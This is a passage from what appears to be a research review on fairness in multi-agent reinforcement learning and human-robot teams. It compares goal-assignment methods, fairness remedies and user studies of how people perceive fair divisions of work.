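During training, a central program assigned each agent a goal at every step and rewarded it for getting closer. Suppose agent 1 is 1 km from goal X and 5 km from goal Y, and agent 2 is 5 km from X and 7 km from Y. Sending agent 1 to X and agent 2 to Y gives the shortest total distance (8 km), but agent 2 travels 7 km of it. The *min-max* assignment swaps the goals, so each agent travels 5 km and the total is 10 km. A third version combined min-max goals with a reward for keeping the distances travelled so far similar.

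Agents were assigned goals only during training. In the tests, they chose their own goals based on what they could see nearby. Training used three agents, and the tests used up to ten. Each cell gives the median fairness (the mean distance divided by its standard deviation, so higher is fairer), followed by the median total distance.

| Agents | Shortest total distance | Min-max goals | Min-max goals and fairness reward |
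|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.86; 4.08 | 2.11; 4.06 | 2.09; 4.04 |
| 5 | 1.36; 5.47 | 1.58; 5.81 | 1.71; 5.60 |
| 7 | 1.16; 7.40 | 1.35; 7.64 | 1.40; 8.12 |
| 10 | 1.05; 10.04 | 1.30; 10.58 | 1.30; 11.68 |

The paper's main result is that, averaged over the four team sizes, the third version was 21% fairer than the first but added 7% to the distance. It added no distance with three agents and 16% with ten.

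Much of that extra distance was wasted. With ten agents, min-max goals alone were just as fair and added only 5% to the distance. Aloor and colleagues found that in crowded spaces, agents trained with the fairness reward loitered to even out the distances. An agent with a short trip can always raise this fairness score by wandering, without helping any agent. A reward based on the longest trip would not encourage this, because an agent with a short trip can't shorten the longest one by traveling farther.

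### Comparing the remedies

Grupen and colleagues impose symmetry strictly in Fair-E and loosely in Fair-ER. Symmetry differs from the other two remedies mainly in what information it requires and whom it suits.

| | Welfare objective | Constraint | Symmetric policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer must measure | Each agent's result, on a common scale | Each agent's result, and how much inequality is acceptable | No individual results |
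| What agents must observe | Usually how they and others have done so far | Usually the same | Something that tells them apart, such as position or a random number |
| Unequal abilities | Suitable, but may cost the team a lot if the worst-off agent is weak | Suitable if the limit is achievable | Suitable only if a lottery can swap the agents |
| Unequal claims | Suitable if the designer first divides each result by the strength of the claim | Suitable with the same adjustment | Unsuitable, since everyone gets equal prospects |
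| Guarantee | The best trade-off under the chosen function, if training finds it | Inequality within the limit on average, if training succeeds | Equal chances, if the task and starting positions are symmetric |
| Main cost | Lower total if the function gives the worst-off a lot of weight | Lower total if the limit is strict, and a risk of levelling down | Poor coordination if agents can't tell whose turn it is |

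The second row is easy to overlook. An agent can't give way to a teammate that is behind unless it knows which one that is, so Zimmer and colleagues let agents see their neighbours' results. If a designer adds a fairness penalty without giving agents this information, the agents are penalised for gaps they can't see.

Welfare objectives and constraints suit more kinds of team than symmetry does, but their guarantees depend on training. Symmetry is built into the policy, so it guarantees fairness even if the team performs badly. The methods can also be combined, since symmetric policies give agents equal chances over many episodes and a constraint could limit inequality within any single episode.

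### Choosing a remedy

A designer can start with the simplest remedy and move on only if it doesn't fit.

1. *Leave the roles alone and compensate.* If one company owns all the agents and nobody else is affected, unequal roles may need no remedy. If different owners bear the costs and money can make up for them, the team can keep its most productive roles while the owners settle up.
2. *Assign the work directly.* If the designer knows the tasks in advance, as with 100 rounds of operating a machine, a rota is cheaper and more reliable than a learned solution.
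3. *Draw lots or use symmetric policies.* These suit identical agents when equal chances are enough. A lottery over trained roles keeps the team's performance, provided the agents can run one another's policies.
4. *Set a constraint.* This fits when the people with claims can name a limit, such as "no robot does more than 60% of the work". The designer should measure inequality over the period those people care about and require a minimum team return, so that the team can't meet the limit by failing.
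5. *Use a welfare objective.* This fits when nobody can name a limit but people can say what they would give up. With Gini weights of 1/2 and 1/4, the team accepts a loss of up to 2 for the better-off agent to gain 1 for the worse-off one. If results can be negative, Gini or maximin welfare is safer than the α-fair kind.

If the team might include an agent with its own reward, the designer should also test the fair policy against a free rider. A free rider can take everything from teammates that have learned to yield to the worst-off agent.

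Whatever the choice, the designer can check it by training a second team on the plain team reward, with several random seeds, and comparing the two teams' totals and lowest individual results. If the fairness score has improved but the worst-off agent is no better off, the method has only lowered the other agents' results. The designer should also test the method with each part removed in turn. In the ten-agent navigation test, dropping the fairness reward would have cut the distance by about a tenth without making the team less fair.

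## Teams with human members

When a person joins a team, the team score no longer covers everything its members care about. In terms of its training, an agent that learns from a shared reward loses nothing by taking whatever role earns the team the most. A person can want the team to succeed and still find their share of the work tiring or dull, feel that it goes unrecognized, or feel slighted when a teammate gets more turns. Human members therefore have their own claims to fair treatment, in addition to those of any owners or clients.

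Experiments on teams with human members mostly measure *perceived fairness* by asking people to rate how fair a robot or its decisions were. A worker who doesn't know that a teammate has an easier job may rate an unfair division highly, and one who misjudges their own contribution may object to a fair one. Ratings are still useful to a designer because people who feel badly treated may put in less effort or leave, and because a complaint can point to a claim the designer overlooked.

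### Effort and ability

Chang, Pope and colleagues (2020), in *Defining Fairness in Human-Robot Teams*, had 30 people sort items into bins with a robot. The job combined solving maths problems, which suited the robot, with moving objects, which suited people. Each person worked with four versions of the robot, which differed in *fluency* (how promptly the robot acted after the person did) and *effort* (whether it also moved objects as fast as it could, despite being slow at it). Effort raised fairness ratings by 27%.

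The researchers conclude that visible effort matters more than how the team divides the tasks. But one of the low-effort robots moved no objects at all, which left that work to the person. People may have rated the hard-working robot as fairer simply because it took over some of their work.

The study also proposed three measures of equality: everyone does the same number of tasks, everyone does the same number of tasks they are good at, or everyone does the same number of each type of task. Chang, Trafton and colleagues (2021), in *Unfair! Perceptions of Fairness in Human-Robot Teams*, checked whether measures like these match people's judgments. They showed 95 people online an animation of a robot and two workers, Chris and Pat, preparing a restaurant. Chris was best at moving boxes and Pat at cutting flowers. For two workers, the equality of capability is

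$$E_c = \frac{m_1}{M_1} - \frac{m_2}{M_2}$$

where $M_i$ is the number of tasks that suit worker $i$ and $m_i$ is how many of these the worker did. In the unbalanced version, the robot moved some of the boxes itself, so Chris moved three of the six while Pat cut all six bunches of flowers. $E_c$ was then −0.5. The researchers separately varied whether the robot spent equal time on each worker's type of task or worked only alongside Chris. The table gives average ratings out of 7.

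| What the question asked about | Robot's time equal | Robot's time unequal | Capability equal | Capability unequal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's time with each worker | 5.59 | 4.17 | 5.33 | 4.51 |
| Chances to do what each does best | 5.55 | 4.11 | 5.61 | 4.14 |

Both measures matched the ratings, but people didn't judge time and capability separately. When asked only about capability, they marked the robot down about as much for unequal time (1.44 points) as for unequal capability (1.47). The researchers call this a *bleed-over effect*.

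It is less clear whom the unequal capability harmed. The researchers treat Pat as the victim, although Pat got to do more of the work he was best at. One observer thought the robot had "robbed Chris of his chance" to do what he was good at. The measure gives the size of a gap but can't show whether doing the task one is best at is a privilege or a burden.

All three members did six tasks in every version, so the study couldn't test whether ratings fall when workloads are unequal.

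### A guaranteed share of turns

In *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (Claure, Chen and colleagues, 2019), pairs of strangers played Tetris online for a shared score. A program decided who controlled the falling pieces in each of 30 turns. Both players wanted the highest team score, so neither had a reason within the game to mind who played.

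The program had to learn who was better while the game was in progress. On a free turn, it picked the player with the highest value of

$$\bar{r}_i + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{n_i}}$$

Here $\bar{r}_i$ is the player's average score per turn so far, on a standard scale, $n_i$ is the number of turns they have had and $T$ is the total number of turns. The second term favours players with few turns, for whom the program has less data. To guarantee each player a share $v$, the program divided the game into blocks of $1/v$ turns and reserved one turn per block for each player. A 25% guarantee therefore left half of the turns free, a 33% guarantee left a third free, and a 50% guarantee made the players alternate.

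Among 282 players, those who scored worse than their partner trusted the system more with a 33% guarantee than with a 25% one. The evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports a p-value of 0.025 for the overall difference in trust, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.045. The 50% guarantee didn't produce significantly more trust than the 25% one.

Perceived fairness didn't differ significantly between the three guarantees. But in the 25% group, weaker players rated their own number of pieces as less fair than stronger players did (3.97 versus 4.82 out of 7). One player wrote that favouring the more competent partner "makes sense but was why it felt unfair". Another thought the better player deserved more pieces.

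Larger guarantees didn't significantly lower the team's score. Weaker players scored less per turn in the 25% group, and Claure and colleagues suggest that people with few turns may have tried less hard. The program could also have produced this pattern, because it gives fewer turns to a player who starts badly, so that player has fewer chances to raise their average.

A later study shows when a guarantee should cost the team nothing. Chen, Cuellar and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits*, let the program take account of the type of task. If a fraction $q_j$ of the tasks are of type $j$, and person $i$ gets a task of that type with probability $p_{ij}$, the guarantee is

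$$\sum_j q_j\, p_{ij} \geq v \quad \text{for every person } i$$

Suppose A is better at 90% of the questions in a quiz and B is better at the other 10%. Sending every question to the better player already gives B 10%, so guaranteeing B that share changes nothing. Guaranteeing B 30% would send B another 20 of every 100 questions, all of which A would answer better.

The researchers tested this on 37 pairs, each with one person from India and one from the United States, who answered questions about both countries. Two programs assigned the questions, and both guaranteed each player a third of them. Teams got 56.4% right when the program tracked how well each person did on each country, and 48.8% when it used only their overall records. Fairness ratings were no worse with the program that tracked results by country. Since both programs made the same guarantee, the gain came from matching questions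 to people, much as matching tasks to skills helped the simulated hospital teams.

### When the unfair treatment happens

People's fairness ratings also depend on when they are asked. In *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (Claure, Candon and colleagues, 2024), 40 people played Space Invaders against a robot called Shutter while a second robot, Nao, helped one side or the other. In one two-minute game, Nao helped both sides equally. In the other two, it helped only one side for either the first or the second minute. Players then watched a recording, rated Nao's fairness out of 5 at three moments, and gave an overall rating at the end.

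| Game | Start | Middle | End | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided help in the first minute | 2.88 | 1.92 | 2.22 | 1.60 |
| One-sided help in the second minute | 2.82 | 3.28 | 1.82 | 1.63 |

Ratings fell after the one-sided help, and a minute of equal help afterwards didn't clearly restore them. But overall ratings were almost the same whether the unfairness came early or late, and both ratings were far below the 3.48 for equal help. Watching the recording first may have kept players from giving too much weight to the last minute.

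Players favoured by the robot Nao rated it only slightly fairer overall than players it disadvantaged (2.45 against 1.96 across the three games), and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Unequal help lowered trust in Nao's performance and morals, although players marked about 41% of the moral questions as not applicable to a robot.

*The Dynamics of Human Fairness Judgments towards a Robot* (Claure, Narcomey and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies. The first appears to be a new analysis of the same 40 people from an earlier study rather than a replication, since the design and participant numbers match and the average ratings are nearly identical.

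The second study is new. It had 36 pairs of people play side by side, each trying to reach their own target score for a $2 bonus, while a robot helped them. The game paused every minute for ratings. Players gave biased help an average of 2.87 out of 5 and unbiased help 3.71. ("Unbiased" included helping whoever was behind, so it didn't always mean equal help.)

Players' expectations affected their final ratings, given once they knew who had earned the bonus. Those who had expected unbiased help rated biased help 2.11 and unbiased help 3.85. Among those who had expected bias, the difference was smaller and not significant (2.66 against 3.43). A low rating can therefore partly reflect a broken expectation or a disappointing result. Neither experiment had a shared team reward, so both are only indirect evidence about how people on such a team would react.

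### The cookie-decorating experiments

In *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams*, Chang, Baraka and colleagues (2025) tried to design a fair allocation rule by alternating simulations with small user studies. In their task, a robot gives two people cookies to decorate in timed rounds. Square cookies are harder than letter cookies because people build each letter by clicking individual boxes instead of dragging whole letters into place.

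Each person has an ability and a preference score between 0 and 1 for each type. With $c_{ij}$ as person $i$'s ability at type $j$ and $T_{ij}$ as the number of rounds they spend on it, the equal-capability measure is

$$F_c = \frac{\sum_j \left(c_{1j}T_{1j} - c_{2j}T_{2j}\right)}{\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(T_{1j} + T_{2j}\right)}$$

A value of 0 means both people contribute the same amount of ability-weighted work. Suppose there are eight rounds of each type, and each person works eight rounds. Person A scores 1.0 at letters and 0.3 at squares, and Person B scores 0.7 at letters and 0.2 at squares.

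| Letter rounds for A | Letter rounds for B | A's contribution | B's contribution | Total | $F_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 9.6 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 8.6 | 0.05 |

The efficient allocation gives A all the letters, while the most equal one gives A the letters in only three rounds, because A has to contribute less for B to catch up.

The full "Fair" algorithm also used a corresponding measure for preferences, $F_p$, and minimized $|(F_c + F_p)/2|$. This means a gap in one person's favour on ability can cancel a gap in the other's favour on preference. If $F_c$ is 0.5 and $F_p$ is −0.5, the team gets a perfect score although neither ability nor preference is equal. That trade may sometimes be reasonable, but the people involved might not think so.

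The researchers simulated 500,000 teams with random scores and compared the Fair algorithm with one that maximized efficiency. In 7,072 of them (1.4%), the Fair algorithm's fairness score was more than 0.6 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. They built the user study around these teams, where people should have found the difference easiest to notice.

Each of the six participants met a supposed teammate, who was an actor, and then worked with a simulated teammate whose scores came from one of the selected teams. Teams worked first under the efficient algorithm, completing an average of 24.55 cookies, and then under the Fair one, completing 19.23. The simulation predicted a fairness rating of 7 out of 7 for the Fair algorithm, but participants gave it 3.33 overall, compared with 2.67 for the efficient one. They rated the Fair algorithm slightly lower than the efficient one (3.67 against 4.00) on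 whether the robot was fair in letting people do what they were best at.

Chang and colleagues concluded that the most capable members objected to equalized allocations and wanted more of the tasks they did best, in proportion to their ability.

### Fair-equity

The researchers then turned to a theory by the psychologist J. Stacy Adams, in which people judge fairness by comparing what they and others get in return for what they put in. Their *fair-equity* measure counts preferred work as the return and ability as the input:

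$$F_E = \frac{\sum_j p_{1j}T_{1j}}{\sum_j c_{1j}} - \frac{\sum_j p_{2j}T_{2j}}{\sum_j c_{2j}}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is how much person $i$ likes task type $j$. The division is fair when the two ratios are equal. The new Fair-Efficient Algorithm gives 70% of the weight to efficiency and 30% to closing the gap between the ratios.

Fair-equity doesn't quite address the complaint that led to it, because the most capable people wanted more of the work they were good at, and the measure gives them more of the work they like. The second user study was designed so that the two would conflict. All seven participants were more capable than their simulated teammate, and on average they were best at letters but strongly preferred squares.

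| | Efficient | Fair-Efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Cookies completed | 16.30 | 14.45 |
| Participant's rounds on their best task | 8.00 | 4.43 |
| Participant's rounds on their preferred task | 0.00 | 3.57 |
| Teammate's rounds on its best task | 0.00 | 3.57 |
| Fairness rating for ability | 5.57 | 5.14 |
| Fairness rating for preferences | 3.71 | 5.14 |
| Overall fairness rating | 4.86 | 5.00 |

The new algorithm gave participants more of the work they preferred, and they rated it higher for considering their preferences. The researchers had told them beforehand which robot did this, which may have influenced the rating. The new algorithm also cut participants' rounds on their best task almost in half, and teams using it completed 11% fewer cookies. When four people were asked which robot they would choose next time, two picked each robot.

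The measure can also reward levelling down. Suppose A's abilities add up to 1.2 and B's to 1.0. If both spend eight rounds on work they like at 0.9, their ratios are 6.0 and 7.2, a gap of 1.2. If both spend eight rounds on work they like at only 0.1, the ratios are 0.67 and 0.8, and the gap falls to 0.13. Ranked by fair-equity alone, the second plan comes first, although it is worse for both people.

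Samples of six and seven people can reveal a serious mismatch, such as a predicted rating of 7 and an actual one of 3.33, but are too small to establish small differences. In the second study, one participant changing a rating by one point would account for the overall gap of 0.14. If the differences between people's ratings of the two robots had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the margin of error would be about 1.6 points with six people and 1.4 with seven. The researchers therefore ran no statistical tests.

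The order of the sessions is another problem that more participants wouldn't solve. Everyone used the efficient algorithm first, so practice could have raised the cookie count under the fairer one and hidden part of the drop in output it caused.

### Members and supervisors

Observers in the 2021 study favoured equal capability, but participants in the 2025 study did not. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is because the observers judged the team from outside, as a supervisor would, while the participants were members with something to lose.

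Another possible explanation is that the tasks differed. Chris and Pat had different strengths, so each could do what they were best at without taking anything from the other. In the cookie task, both people were usually best at letters, so every round of letters for one meant one fewer for the other. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to show observers and members the same allocation.

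Neither a member's view nor a supervisor's settles whether a division of work is fair. A member knows how tiring or dull the work is for them but may not know how it is for a teammate. A supervisor can compare everyone's workload but may miss burdens that leave no record. Members may also disagree with each other, as the stronger and weaker Tetris players did. Only the more capable member gave an opinion in the second cookie study, so it can't show whether the other would accept fair-equity.

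### Which measures the ratings support

The Tetris results give some support to constraints that set a minimum share, and to reporting the lowest individual result. They don't show that shares must be equal, or that 33% is the right minimum for other tasks. They also suggest recording which member gets the least, because a low share may affect trust differently from a high one. Jain's index and the Gini coefficient don't identify that member.

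Evidence for measuring fairness by number of tasks or distance travelled is mixed. Habibian and Losey (2022), in *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams*, showed people pairs of robot teams and asked which they would rather join. In a cooking game, where fairness meant an equal number of tasks, 77% chose the fairer team, compared with 47% in a pursuit game, where it meant equal effort based on distance. People may find task counts easier to see than distances, but the games also differed in other ways.

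The bleed-over effect is a reason to doubt any measure based on a single outcome, because a robot team could score perfectly on captures while its human member resents the extra walking. The equal-capability measure is the most doubtful of those tested, at least when several people are best at the same task. The Space Invaders ratings support checking fairness over short periods as well as over a whole run, since a fair second minute didn't clearly make up for an unfair first one. None of these experiments tested whether people accept having lasting roles assigned by lottery, which would be fair ex ante.

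In most of these studies, a robot assigned the turns, tasks or help, so the results are only indirect evidence about roles that emerge from training. People may react differently when nobody has decided who gets the dull job. In the 2024 study, Claure and colleagues tested a theory that people call an act unfair when it harms them, the actor could have acted otherwise, and the act breaks a moral norm. Ratings of unfairness correlated most strongly with players' judgments of whether the robot had broken a moral norm (0.80) and least strongly with their judgments of whether it had alternatives (0.49). But most players thought Nao had alternatives, so the study provides little evidence about roles that nobody chose.

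Having a say in who does what may also matter. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026), people assembled puzzles with a robot. In one condition, nearly all felt forced to work on particular pieces; they felt freer and more engaged when they could direct the collaboration. An emergent role could feel just as forced if the agents never adapt to what the person wants to do.

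Experiments that pair people with trained agents could test whether people see roles that nobody assigned as fair, but they have asked about other things. In *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023), 130 people played a cooking game with trained agents and rated the teamwork, the agent's contribution and how well they understood its intentions. One agent always moved counterclockwise around the kitchen, and the researchers credit this habit for its good results with people. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) asked 73 players of the same game whether the agent adapted to them, got in their way or frustrated them. Neither study asked whether the person ended up with an unfair share of the work. A future study could ask this and compare the answers with a log of who did which job.
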